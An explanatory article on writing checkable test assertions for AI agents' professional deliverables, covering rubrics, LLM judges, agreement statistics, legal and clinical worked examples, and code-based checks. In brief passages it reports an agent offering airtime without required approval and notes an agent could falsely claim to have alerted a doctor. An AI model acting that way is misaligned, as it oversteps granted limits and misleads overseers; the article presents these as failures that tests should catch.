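# Turning the Legal, Medical and Audit Work of AI Agents into Checkable Test Assertions

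## What a test needs, and why professional documents resist it

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works towards a goal by calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. Agents now draft deal memos, replies to patients and reports on financial controls. Someone has to establish that this finished work, called the deliverable, is good enough before a client or a patient relies on it. Software engineers have long used automated tests for this kind of question, but these work best when there is one right answer that somebody can write down beforehand, which is rarely the case for professional documents.

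A test has three parts: an input, a run of the program on that input, and an assertion, which is a statement about the result that the test evaluates as true or false. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, illustrates this with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. The tester supplies 1900, the function returns "false", and the test passes because the assertion requires "false". To write that assertion, somebody had to know that years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400.

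Testers call this source of the right answer the test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the classic survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, uses the term a little more widely, for any procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour. An oracle may be a formal specification, an older version of the program or a second program that ought to agree with the first. Often none of these exists, and working out the right answers by hand takes too much work. This is the oracle problem. When every other source fails, a person who knows the field has to act as the oracle.

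Suppose a tenant gives notice on 1 May and an agent has to work out when the lease can end. One memo reads, "You may terminate on 60 days' written notice, so the lease can end on 30 June." Another reads, "Earliest exit: 30 June. The lease requires sixty days' notice in writing." Both are correct, but a test that compares each memo character by character with the first will fail the second. A search for the phrase "60 days" will also fail the second memo, which spells the number out, and will pass a wrong memo stating that "60 days' notice is not enough." In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined 17 widely used agent benchmarks and provided a checklist that requires text comparisons to allow for equivalent wordings, and phrase searches to also handle negation and agents that list every possible answer.

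Exact matching can fail even on a single number. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results. Among other faults, the grading rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after fixes to the benchmark and with less restrictive software around the model.

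*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness in agents as "distributional rather than point-valued". One input can have many acceptable outputs, and which ones are acceptable may depend on the reader. For example, a product manager and a technical lead need different answers to the same query. An assertion therefore has to accept legitimate variation and still catch real errors.

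### Why the same request gives different documents

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around it, which reads that text, runs the tools and decides what happens next. If the model writes a request to look up a customer's account, the harness parses the request, queries the database, adds the result to the model's context and calls the model again. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write the cycle as

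S → Y → A → O → S′

The model generates an output Y from a state S, which consists of the goal, the conversation, the memory, the tools and the surroundings. The harness turns Y into an action A, the environment returns an observation O, and the harness updates the state. Any test of an agent therefore tests the model and the harness together.

An agent's output can vary at several points. The model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, usually drawing it at random from a probability distribution. One different token can produce a different search query, which retrieves a different document and leads to a different memo. Developers can set temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero so that the model always picks the most likely token. In practice, even this does not make the output repeatable. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers at the AI company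 Thinking Machines sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are true.

The cause was the load on the server. A server handles requests in batches whose size depends on the load. The batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. When the engineers kept the order constant, all 1,000 texts came out identical. This does not make the rest of the cycle repeatable, because web pages, databases and the time still change.

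Differences between runs can be more serious than the one about Feynman's birthplace. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated organisations for a working day and ran each of 100 tasks three times. In one task, the agent is a television programming director. A network broadcast displaces an advertiser's show, and the agent may not offer a replacement slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing. The best agent, Astra 6.2, passed every check on one run but offered the airtime without approval on the other two. Across the benchmark, it solved 84.0% of tasks at least once but only 50.0% on all three runs. A single pass is weak evidence that the agent will pass again. For this reason, *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2025) separates an atomic oracle, which judges one execution, from an aggregated oracle, which judges many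 executions of the same test.

### Four ways to decide an assertion

A grader is whatever decides whether an assertion holds, and the cheapest grader is code. An assertion graded by code is called a deterministic check because it gives the same verdict every time on the same input. It can confirm that a reservation exists in a database or that a column adds up, but it can easily give the wrong verdict when a valid answer takes a form the check's author did not foresee.

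A person can grade with a rubric, a list of criteria, often weighted. Each criterion is an assertion in ordinary language, such as "The memo gives 30 June as the earliest exit date", which the person marks as met or not met. Anyone who reads English would pass both lease memos on that criterion, but reading them takes time and money.

An LLM judge is a language model that checks a deliverable against a criterion and returns a verdict, usually with a reason. It can assess answers however they are worded, at a scale no human grader could match. But its verdicts can vary between runs, and Anthropic advises developers to calibrate it against human experts.

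In an expert panel, several specialists grade independently and a set procedure settles their differences. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), two practising investment bankers judged each of 2,464 criteria on 24 banking tasks, and a senior reviewer resolved their disagreements.

A rubric states the standard and a grader applies it, so developers mostly don't have to choose between "a rubric or a judge", as they sometimes put it. In the banking study, the same criteria went first to the bankers and then to four automated graders built on language models. Mughal and Bilal argue that "LLM as a judge" names only the mechanism that produces a verdict, and that the verdict's authority has to come from somewhere else. They suggest asking what one would point to in defending the verdict. If the judge used a rubric, one can point to a criterion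 that a lawyer wrote. If it was told only to decide whether the memo is correct, the verdict rests only on what the model absorbed in training. Just over half of the studies in their review reach verdicts with no specification at all. Their ranking of sources is a conceptual argument, and they did not measure whether better-grounded verdicts are more often right. Still, a developer who has to explain a failed test to a law firm partner will want the criterion.

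So a developer has to decide how to write the standard and who or what applies it, and the second choice can differ for each criterion. For example, code can check the date in the lease memo while a model checks whether the explanation is clear.

### Measuring a grader

If graders differ in quality, a developer needs to measure how good each one is. In a hypothetical case, a panel has settled the verdicts on 100 criteria, an LLM judge has graded the same 100, and the panel's verdicts are treated as correct.

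| | Panel: met | Panel: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Judge: not met | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The 10 in the upper row are false passes, where the judge returned "met" on criteria that the deliverable did not meet. They are 50% of the 20 unmet criteria. The 4 in the lower row are false fails, 5% of the 80 met criteria. Barr and colleagues call a test oracle sound if it never gives a false pass and complete if it never gives a false fail, and they note that in general an oracle cannot be both.

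Raw agreement is the share of identical verdicts, here (76 + 10) / 100, or 86%. This figure overstates the judge's ability, because a grader that returned "met" every time, without opening the file, would score 80%. Dücker and colleagues make the same calculation for their banking criteria, where approving everything scores 66.3% and detects no errors.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would give. As *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* sets it out, chance agreement comes from each grader's totals. The judge returned "met" 86% of the time and the panel 80%, so they would both land on "met" by chance in 0.86 × 0.80 = 0.688 of cases, and both on "not met" in 0.14 × 0.20 = 0.028. Together that makes 0.716. Then

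κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.86 − 0.716) / (1 − 0.716) ≈ 0.51

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, which is also the score of the grader that approves everything. Raw agreement and kappa can also differ widely with real graders. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports two LLM judges with 78.5% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.53.

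Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of correct verdicts on met criteria and the share on unmet criteria. Here it is (76/80 + 10/20) / 2 = (0.95 + 0.50) / 2 = 72.5%. Marking every criterion as met would score 50%.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that balanced accuracy is the right measure for choosing a judge, and the invented judge illustrates one of their reasons. If it grades a better agent's work, in which 95% of criteria are met, and makes errors at the same two rates, only the mix of met and unmet criteria has changed. Yet raw agreement rises to about 93% and kappa falls to about 0.37, while balanced accuracy stays at 72.5%.

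Their other reason is that a judge's errors shrink the measured difference between two agents. If the judge passes a share TPR of the met criteria and a share FPR of the unmet ones, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. For the invented judge this factor is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, so an agent that truly meets 20 percentage points more criteria appears to lead by only 9 points. In one of their cases, on detecting safety violations, a judge that caught 57% of the violations had higher raw accuracy (90%) than one that caught 76% (85%). Balanced accuracy reversed the order, at 0.75 against 0.81.

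Kappa is still useful when neither grader can be assumed correct, as when two lawyers mark the same memo. Balanced accuracy needs a settled reference and weighs both kinds of error equally. A clinic may not want that, because a false pass on a missed drug interaction can hurt a patient, while a false fail leads to an unnecessary second check. Reports should therefore give both error rates alongside any single score. Some studies, including the banking one, instead use F1 on the unmet criteria. F1 combines the share of unmet criteria that the judge caught (10 of 20) with the share of criteria it marked unmet that really were (10 of 14), and comes to 0.59 here.

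### Reliability and validity

All of these numbers rest on the assumption that the panel's verdict is worth measuring. A grader is reliable if repeated grading gives the same verdict, and valid if that verdict measures what matters. Graders written in code show most clearly that a grader can be reliable without being valid, because they are perfectly repeatable. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent which returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks. Some of those tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the code would wrongly pass an empty response every time because it could not distinguish silence from a justified refusal.

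Language models can be wrong just as consistently. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) re-examined his own experiment, in which three agents planned a trip and one had instructions naming the wrong destination. An LLM judge flagged every statement that contradicted the true facts. When the agents could read each other's full outputs, the share of facts it flagged rose from 0.289 to 0.554, and Rodrigues at first thought the error was spreading through the team. He then had three judges from different vendors label whether each output asserted the wrong value or only reported it as someone else's. These labels showed no increase in asserted errors (−0.02, with a confidence interval that includes zero). Of 50 outputs by teammates who had seen the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to another source and none asserted it. The new judges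 reproduced most of the original rise when they scored the old way, so the problem was the question the judge was given, and a better model would not have fixed it. No human has yet checked these labels, and they cover only one harness and 13 scenarios. But a judge given the same instruction would also flag an audit report that quotes a client's misstated figure in order to correct it.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured whether judges keep their verdict when an edit is harmless and change it when the edit matters. It measured both because a thermometer stuck at one reading is also perfectly steady. The judges had to decide whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Some edits altered only features such as register, clause order or length, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others altered the claim itself so that, according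 to human annotators, the correct verdict changed. Across seven judges, the verdict held under 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed under only 31.9% of the ones that mattered. The judges responded more often when an edit made a claim cover more cases than when it only made the claim more confident, as changing a lawyer's "may" to "will" does.

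## Breaking a deliverable into assertions

A judge's verdict depends heavily on the question it answers, so a developer has to replace "Is this memo good?" with narrower questions. Lawyers do something similar when they review a colleague's work. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, interviewed four of them. One goes through an answer sentence by sentence and checks each one against the contract. Another starts from what the answer should contain, so if the contract has five exceptions, all five must be there. The first method catches mistakes in what the answer says, but a reviewer needs the second to notice that an exception is missing.

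A rubric is a list of this kind. A developer and a specialist can write one together in six steps:

1. List the decisions that the reader will take from the document.
2. For each decision, list the facts, figures, conclusions and warnings it depends on.
3. Write each of these as one statement that a grader can answer with yes or no.
4. Name the file in which the statement must hold and the evidence that settles it.
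5. Add prohibitions, which state what the document must not contain.
6. Assign each assertion to code, a language model or a person.

### The change-of-control memo

The legal AI company Harvey has published a set of 1,250 tasks for legal agents, with more than 75,000 criteria written by experts. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes one task in detail. In this task, a buyer wants to acquire the fictional company Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. Many commercial contracts contain a change-of-control provision, which gives the other party rights, such as ending the contract, when a company changes owners. The agent has to find these provisions, assess the risk to the deal and write a report for the deal team and the board. The task's page in an independent viewer, *Analyze Change of Control Provisions Across Target's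 Material Contracts*, lists 19 source documents and one required file, `coc-analysis-report.docx`.

Harvey's rubric for the report has 57 criteria. They cover nine legal issues that the task's designers planted in the documents, with four to nine criteria per issue. The criteria address the underlying facts, the severity of the risk, the financial exposure and the recommended action.

A developer could arrive at the same four parts by starting from the readers' decisions. The board has to decide whether to go ahead at this price, and the deal team has to decide which consents to obtain before closing and which terms to renegotiate. One of the contracts, the Pinnacle licence, is exclusive now but becomes non-exclusive after a change of control. To decide whether to ask Pinnacle for a waiver, the deal team needs to know that the licence will lose its exclusivity, how serious that is, how much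 money is at risk and what the company can do about it. An audit report on unapproved payments would need much the same information.

Past failures are another source of assertions. In *Parthenon Law*, Geng and Liu (2026) analysed 12,510 agent runs on Harvey's tasks. About two thirds of all failures fell into five classes: missing facts; numbers and dates; the use of legal rules; the form of the deliverable; and coverage. The mix was stable across all 24 practice areas, so a developer with no failure data of their own could start with these classes.

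The third step is where vague criteria get in. Suppose a first draft of the rubric contains the line "The report discusses the risks of the Pinnacle licence adequately." Two lawyers can read "adequately" differently, and if the report fails, the developer doesn't learn what to fix. Four checkable criteria can replace it:

| Part | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Facts | The report states that the Pinnacle licence changes from exclusive to non-exclusive after a change of control. |
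| Severity | The report rates the loss of exclusivity under the Pinnacle licence as a high risk. |
| Exposure | The report puts annual revenue under the Pinnacle licence at $12 million, within 1%. |
| Action | The report recommends obtaining a written waiver from Pinnacle before closing. |

Only the first example follows a criterion Harvey has described publicly. The other three, including the $12 million figure, are illustrations. Each criterion contains the expected answer, so the grader only has to look for it, without redoing the legal analysis. Many of the investment-banking criteria that Dücker and colleagues studied work the same way, giving a value with a tolerance, such as "within ±5% of $102.1bn".

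A criterion joined by "and" is often two criteria. If one line requires the report to identify the change to the licence and to recommend a waiver, neither pass nor fail is accurate for a report that does only the first. But a developer can also split criteria too finely. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a benchmark of legal research questions, required the attorneys who wrote its criteria to judge each one necessary for a correct answer and all of them together sufficient. A developer can test any rubric this way by checking whether a correct memo could fail any criterion and whether a wrong memo could pass them all. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal tasks, also had rules against testing the same legal point twice and against excessive requirements.

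There doesn't seem to be a standard number of criteria per task. *LexRubric* averages 19, Harvey averages about 60, and the banking tasks have a median of 104.

Splitting the work contract by contract can also miss issues that span several contracts. A report could describe every contract correctly and still not tell the deal team that two consents are due in the same week. Harvey's rubric therefore checks whether the report totals the exposure, gives a single timeline for all consents and waivers, and reconciles the agreements' different definitions of "change of control."

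### Naming the evidence and adding prohibitions

Harvey ties each criterion to a particular file among the agent's deliverables. *RRSI* (2026) ran agents on Harvey's tasks and used an LLM judge to check the deliverable against one criterion at a time. If a file was missing, every criterion that depended on it failed. Because such a judge can't see the other criteria, each one has to name its subject in full. Given only "The report rates this risk as high", the judge couldn't tell which risk was meant.

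The developer should also record which source proves the statement, here a clause in `pinnacle-license.docx`, so that a reviewer can check the rubric. But the rubric shouldn't require the agent to cite that source when another would do equally well. In a separate set of Harvey tasks, agents search a simulated law firm's files. One criterion covered the final agreed adjustments to a borrower's earnings. It accepted only an internal memo as proof, even though the signed credit agreement lists the same adjustments. *Recursa* (2026) reports a corrected version that accepts any document from the same matter that directly establishes the fact, but not one that only mentions the topic.

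A correct answer sometimes has to cite particular sources. *Legal Research Bench* specifies which authorities an answer must cite and fails any answer that contains an invalid link.

Prohibitions catch false alarms and invented problems. Without them, a report that rated every contract in the folder as a high risk would meet all the criteria about the real risks. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) includes yes-or-no checks for a security report on a company's cloud storage. All the containers in one storage account are private, so one check is whether the report avoids claiming that the account has a public container.

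A prohibition's wording has to distinguish claiming something from mentioning it, which the contradiction judge that Rodrigues re-examined failed to do. The corrected prohibitions in *Recursa* list the legal matters that an answer may count as qualifying. An answer breaks the rule only if it claims that some other matter qualifies, so it can still discuss a matter to explain why it doesn't. For the Crestview report, a prohibition might read: "The report does not claim that any contract outside this list requires consent. It may name other contracts to explain why they do not."

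An empty file meets every prohibition, so each one needs a positive criterion beside it.

Some assertions apply only under a condition. One check in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* tests whether any statements the report makes about three optional security settings are accurate, and the judge is told to answer "yes" if the report mentions none of them. This is simple, but a "yes" can then mean either that the statements were accurate or that the report made none. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading open-text legal answers, recommends recording "not applicable" separately from "not met". It also has separate categories for cases where the grader is uncertain and cases where the check itself failed.

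### A reply to a patient with chest pain

The same steps work for a much shorter document. Suppose a 58-year-old man writes to his clinic that he has had a tight feeling in his chest for an hour and his left arm aches, and asks for an appointment this week. An agent replies. The decision he will take from the reply is whether to call an ambulance. Five assertions for it, which a clinician would have to approve, might be:

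| Assertion | Evidence | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| The reply tells the patient to call emergency services now. | The reply | LLM judge |
| The emergency number in the reply is the correct one for the patient's country. | The reply and the patient's address | Code |
| The reply does not tell the patient that he can wait for an appointment. | The reply | LLM judge |
| If neither the message nor the patient's record shows whether he can safely take aspirin, the reply does not tell him to take it unless a clinician or the emergency operator advises it. | The message, the full record and the reply | LLM judge |
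| The agent alerted the clinician on duty before it sent the reply. | The log of the run | Code |

As with the lease memos, the grader has to judge the meaning rather than the exact wording. "Ring 999 straight away" meets the first assertion, but "Call an ambulance if it gets worse" does not. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) instructs its judge to accept equivalent wording, check conditions and negations, and read the complete reply before deciding that something is missing.

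The aspirin assertion applies only when a fact is missing, and a grader can easily get that condition wrong. According to the same instructions, an empty summary field doesn't prove that the information is missing from the record. An aspirin allergy might appear only in an old hospital letter, where code that checks only the "allergies" field would miss it. If the letter records an allergy, this assertion doesn't apply, and the rubric needs another one that forbids recommending aspirin at all.

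The last assertion is a branch check, since it tests whether the agent took the right path. Only the log can show this, because an agent could write "I have informed the doctor" in its reply without having done so.

### Choosing the grader

Dücker and colleagues offer a way to make the sixth step more systematic. They had a language model describe what a grader would have to do to verify each criterion in a set of banking rubrics, grouped the descriptions into nine kinds of check, and sorted all 2,464 criteria by the main kind of check each one needs. The shares below are theirs, but the choice of grader is a suggestion based on what each check involves.

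| Kind of check | Share of criteria | Grader to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute a figure from its inputs | 21.2% | Code |
| Inspect layout, fonts, colours and branding | 16.5% | Code for specified fonts and colours; a person, or a model that can see the page, for layout |
| Match a constant to the brief or the source data | 16.2% | Code for spreadsheet cells; an LLM judge for figures in prose |
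| Confirm that required sections, files and columns exist | 13.1% | Code |
| Trace a value across sheets or files | 9.2% | Code where formulas link the values; otherwise an LLM judge that can open the files, with spot checks by a person |
| Match labels and headings to the specification | 9.1% | Code, or an LLM judge if other wordings are acceptable |
| Check disclosures and whether the argument fits the analysis | 5.2% | LLM judge, with a specialist where the stakes are high |
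| Check dates and the order of periods | 5.0% | Code |
| Check accounting rules and conventions | 4.6% | Code for identities, such as a balance sheet that must balance; a specialist for the choice of treatment |

About 65% of the criteria check recomputed figures, constants, required parts, labels or dates, for which code is a natural first choice. Code won't be able to check all of these, because agents choose their own layouts and the same total may be in a different cell each time. Dücker and colleagues also point out that even two criteria of the same kind can require a grader to open different files in a different order. Models are less reliable on some kinds of criteria too. On layout and on tracing values across files, all four automated graders in the study gave wrong verdicts on at least 14% of criteria.

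The table comes from one field, but Dücker and colleagues expect the same kinds of check to apply in others. In a clinic, for example, the check on accounting conventions might become a check of doses and contraindications against guidelines. Geng and Liu divide checks on legal work in a similar way. Their system uses code for any requirement that depends on things like arithmetic, dates, citations or the form of a file.

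Of the four Pinnacle criteria, code could check the revenue figure once it has been extracted from the text. An LLM judge could check whether the report mentions the licence change, recommends a waiver and rates the risk as high, but a specialist would have to decide whether "high" is the only acceptable rating.

### Crediting defensible alternatives

One lawyer might rate the loss of exclusivity as a high risk because competitors could then obtain the same rights. Another might rate it as medium because few competitors would want those rights. A rubric that accepts only "high" will fail a good report because its rating differs from the rubric writer's.

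German examination law has had to deal with this problem because state exams control access to the legal profession. Examiners may not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently and with weighty reasons, even if they disagree with it. Nagl traces this rule to two 1991 decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court, and a Bavarian court repeated it in a decision published by Gesetze Bayern (2020), the state's legal database. According to Landesanwaltschaft Bayern (2018), the office that represents the state in administrative courts, the current state of the discipline determines what is defensible. A defensible but weakly argued solution can still earn fewer points than a stronger one.

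Nagl draws from this that criteria should give credit for the argument. A rubric that credits only the result penalises good alternatives and also rewards guessing. For the Pinnacle licence, the specialist could replace the severity criterion with two new ones:

- The report rates the loss of exclusivity under the Pinnacle licence as a medium or high risk.
- The report supports its rating of the Pinnacle licence with a fact from the deal documents.

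A harder case arises when an alternative answer changes what the rest of the document should contain. Suppose another contract forbids "assignment" without consent, and lawyers disagree about whether a sale of the company's shares counts as an assignment. The rubric has a criterion A on this question and a criterion B, which requires a plan for obtaining consent by a deadline. Adapted to this contract, Nagl's worked example separates three situations:

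- The report defensibly concludes that no consent is necessary. B does not arise, and the grader should record it as not applicable.
- The contract in fact names share sales explicitly, and the report still concludes that no consent is necessary. A fails. The missing plan is a follow-on error, meaning one that results only from the earlier mistake, and German law forbids examiners to penalise it again.
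- The report makes the same mistake about A but suggests asking for consent as a precaution, and gives the wrong deadline. That is a new error and counts separately.

If B is marked as not applicable, the grader still has to decide what to do with its points. Suppose A is worth four points and B six. If the total stays at ten, a report that defensibly stops at A gets at most four. If the grader rescales the total to four, a shorter piece of work can get full marks. Nagl leaves this choice to a rule that the examiner sets in advance. The choice isn't needed if a deliverable passes only when it meets every applicable criterion, because there are then no points to divide.

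Double counting can also affect the criterion on total exposure, because an agent that gets the Pinnacle revenue wrong will usually get the total wrong too. Code can check the agent's addition by comparing the total with the sum of the report's own figures. But the board will rely on the total, so a test that decides whether the report may go out should compare the total with the correct amount.

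An examination rule that accepts defensible minority views is a limited guide to professional work. It exists to be fair to candidates, but a client who follows such a view may still lose in court. A rubric for client work could therefore add a criterion that the report tells the reader about the opposing view.

It is also unclear how well language models apply such rules. Nagl found no automatic grader of legal answers that anyone had tested on alternative solutions or follow-on errors. On BenGER, a benchmark of German case solutions that he helped to build, the automatic grader compared each answer with a single reference solution. Its assessments differed most from those of human graders on presentation and on results reached by a different line of reasoning. For now, a person should grade any answer whose approach nobody anticipated.

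### Does splitting improve the verdicts?

Many evaluations in medicine still use rating scales. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, six family physicians in Kenya scored answers from 1 to 5 in 11 areas, including omission of critical information. A developer who sees a 3 for omission can't tell what the answer left out.

*A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes an attempt at Google to replace such scales with yes-or-no questions, called Precise Boolean rubrics. In tests on questions about diabetes, cardiovascular disease and obesity, raters agreed significantly more when they used the yes-or-no questions. The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers being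 rated rather than between the raters.

Splitting the scales produced far more questions than human raters could reasonably answer, so the team kept only those that at least two of three medical experts judged relevant to each response. Agreement stayed high, and grading took about half as long as with the rating scales. Google's model Gemini then did the filtering instead, with an average accuracy of 77% against the experts' labels and a gain in agreement equivalent to that from the experts' filtering. That is good enough for average scores but risky for a single critical check, because a response can't fail a question that the filter has wrongly dropped. A question about drug interactions, for example, should always stay in the rubric, with any condition written into the question.

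Higher agreement shows only that the grading is more reliable. To test whether the scores also tracked quality, the team took 141 people with confirmed metabolic conditions and had a model answer health questions about each of them twice, once with the person's full data and once with a prompt that left out key biomarkers and told the model not to use personal health data. An automated grader scored both answers. On the yes-or-no questions, the second answer consistently scored much lower, while on the rating scales the difference was smaller and inconsistent. This is evidence that the yes-or-no scores are valid for detecting one kind of fault, where an answer ignores relevant data such as a patient's blood sugar. Narrow questions may work less well for detecting advice that uses all the data but draws a subtly wrong conclusion.

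The system that Enguehard and colleagues built, LeMAJ, splits the answer instead of the standard. A language model divides an answer about a contract into separate statements, called Legal Data Points. It tags each as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and then adds any important points that are missing. In one example, the question is what the payment terms are. The model marked two statements as correct: that the terms depend on a schedule in another document, and that invoices are due within 45 days. It marked as irrelevant the statement that an order form may set different terms. It also added a missing point, that the supplier may suspend its services if the customer pays late. The scores follow from the counts:

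Correctness = correct / (correct + incorrect) = 2 / (2 + 0) = 1

Precision = correct / (correct + irrelevant) = 2 / (2 + 1) ≈ 0.67

Recall = correct / (correct + missing) = 2 / (2 + 1) ≈ 0.67

Precision and recall combine into an F1 score, also 0.67 here, which serves as the score for relevance.

To see whether this helps human reviewers, the team had legal experts grade answers to 150 contract questions, once on a five-point scale and once by tagging the separate points. Agreement on correctness rose from 0.77 to 0.88, but agreement on relevance hardly changed, from 0.53 to 0.54. The payment example suggests why, since plenty of lawyers would want to know that an order form can override the 45 days. Splitting an answer makes each fact easier to check, but it doesn't determine which facts the reader needs. Some of the gain on correctness may also come from having fewer options to choose between.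 Nagl notes that coarser labels raise agreement partly by discarding information.

Enguehard and colleagues also compared the automated scores with experts' scores. On correctness, LeMAJ's correlation with the experts was 0.70 on public contracts and 0.26 on the company's own. A judge that used the same model to grade each answer as a whole reached only 0.02 and 0.08. The public set included 20 answers that the team had deliberately made wrong or partly wrong, which probably made good and bad answers easier to tell apart. Usually, more than 90% of the answers in the study were fully correct, and with so few errors, a handful of verdicts can change the correlation a lot. LeMAJ clearly did better than the whole-answer judge, but a correlation of 0.26 is too weak to justify relying on it alone.

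Nagl distinguishes LeMAJ's approach from a rubric. A rubric fixes in advance what counts as a good answer and makes somebody accountable for that choice, whereas splitting an answer only organises the checking. A developer could use the rubric to test whether the Crestview report covers the nine issues, and also split the report to help check the many claims that no criterion mentions.

Splitting a deliverable into more assertions doesn't always give better verdicts. Nagl describes a study of four US law school exams in which GPT-5's grades were closer to the professor's when it had the professor's rubric than when it had only a bare prompt. Asking it to score each element of the rubric separately did not improve agreement. The most detailed rubric gave the highest agreement, so a detailed rubric may matter more than detailed scores, though four exams is a small sample.

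JudgmentBench, which Nagl also reviews, poses a stronger challenge. Practising attorneys judged answers to 30 legal tasks, written at three levels of quality. Their rankings from pairwise comparisons had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, while their rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.15. Nobody had validated those rubrics against graded answers, and the three levels differed in every respect at once, which made them easier to tell apart by overall impression. Even so, a developer who only wants to know which of two agents writes better memos may learn more by asking lawyers to compare them directly, though a preference for one memo doesn't show whether it leaves out a consent that the deal needs.

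## Checks that code can decide

Code is usually the best grader when valid answers can take only a few forms. The check must accept every valid answer and reject the rest, which is easy when testing whether a file is missing and much harder when testing how an agent behaved.

### Files, figures, quotations and databases

For the Crestview report, code can look for `coc-analysis-report.docx`, open it and search for the required sections. It should also check that each section contains text, because an agent can write the heading "Timeline of consents" and put nothing under it. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) grades 100 office tasks with code, starting with checks such as whether a file has the right format, opens normally and can still be edited. Editability matters here because a deal team can't correct a table that arrives as a picture.

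A check on a figure needs an expected value and a tolerance. It passes if

|reported − expected| ≤ tolerance × |expected|

A criterion of $12 million within 1% accepts anything from $11.88 million to $12.12 million. But the code must first find the number in the report, where it may appear as "$12m" or "12,000,000", and an unrelated $12 million may appear elsewhere. The simplest solution is to require the key figures in a table with fixed labels. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues drew up from their review of agent benchmarks, asks developers to state any such format in the task. If an agent then ignores the format, they count that as a real failure.

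Reconciling totals across files requires finding several numbers that belong together. Suppose the report gives a total exposure and a spreadsheet lists the exposure under each of nine contracts. Code adds up the nine rows and compares the sum with the total. If the agent rounded each row to the nearest $0.1 million, each row can be off by up to $0.05 million and the sum by up to $0.45 million. Rounding the total can add another $0.05 million. A tolerance of $0.5 million allows for this, but it can also hide a real error of $0.4 million, so the code should compare unrounded cells where it can.

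To check a quotation, code searches for it in the document that the agent cites. It first has to remove differences that don't matter, such as curly quotation marks, extra spaces and words split by a line break. If the agent replaced some words with an ellipsis, the code looks for the remaining parts in order. It should limit the gap between them, or halves of two distant clauses could pass as one sentence. It also needs a minimum length for quotations, since a phrase as short as "the Company" appears in almost every contract.

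Some agents change records instead of writing documents, and code can then compare the final state of the database with the correct one. τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, does this for airline bookings. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses these tasks, describes the method. The grader takes a fresh copy of the database, replays the correct actions on it and compares the result with the database that the agent left behind. The agent must also have told the customer every fact that the case requires:

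task success = database matches × required facts given

Each factor is either 0 or 1, so a single wrong entry or missing fact fails the task.

Zhu and colleagues set three conditions for this kind of comparison. The accepted states must include every state that a successful agent could reach. If a patient asks for any appointment on Tuesday, for example, every free slot that day is correct. The comparison must also cover records unrelated to the task, or it will miss an agent that cancels someone else's appointment. Finally, the expected state must be complex enough that an agent is unlikely to reach it by a trivial or random change.

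### The path taken at a decision point

The end result doesn't always show whether the agent did the right thing. For example, the clinic's reply to the patient with chest pain looks the same whether or not the agent alerted a clinician first, so a branch check has to test the steps that led to the reply.

Part of that path depends on the harness. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "LLM-dependent harness code" for the parts of the harness whose behaviour depends on the model's output. In the paper's example, the model outputs a tool's name and arguments. The harness looks up the name in a list, decodes the arguments and calls the tool. The call fails if the name isn't on the list or the arguments are malformed. On average, the existing tests of the ten agents studied run less than half of this kind of code.

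A developer can test this code without a real model. A stand-in, which programmers call a mock, returns an output that the developer wrote in advance, and the test asserts what the harness does with it. In pseudocode, two such tests for the clinic might be:

```
test "an emergency alerts the clinician before the reply":
    model = scripted_model(urgency = "emergency",
                           text = "Call 999 now.")
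    actions = run_harness(model, patient_message)
    assert actions == ["alert_clinician", "send_reply"]

test "an unknown label goes to a person":
    model = scripted_model(urgency = "quite urgent",
                           text = "Please rest.")
    actions = run_harness(model, patient_message)
    assert actions == ["send_to_human_review"]
```

Because the model's output is fixed, a failure points to a fault in the harness. The second test covers a label that the developer never planned for. A real model might produce such a label only once in several hundred runs, but the script produces it every time.

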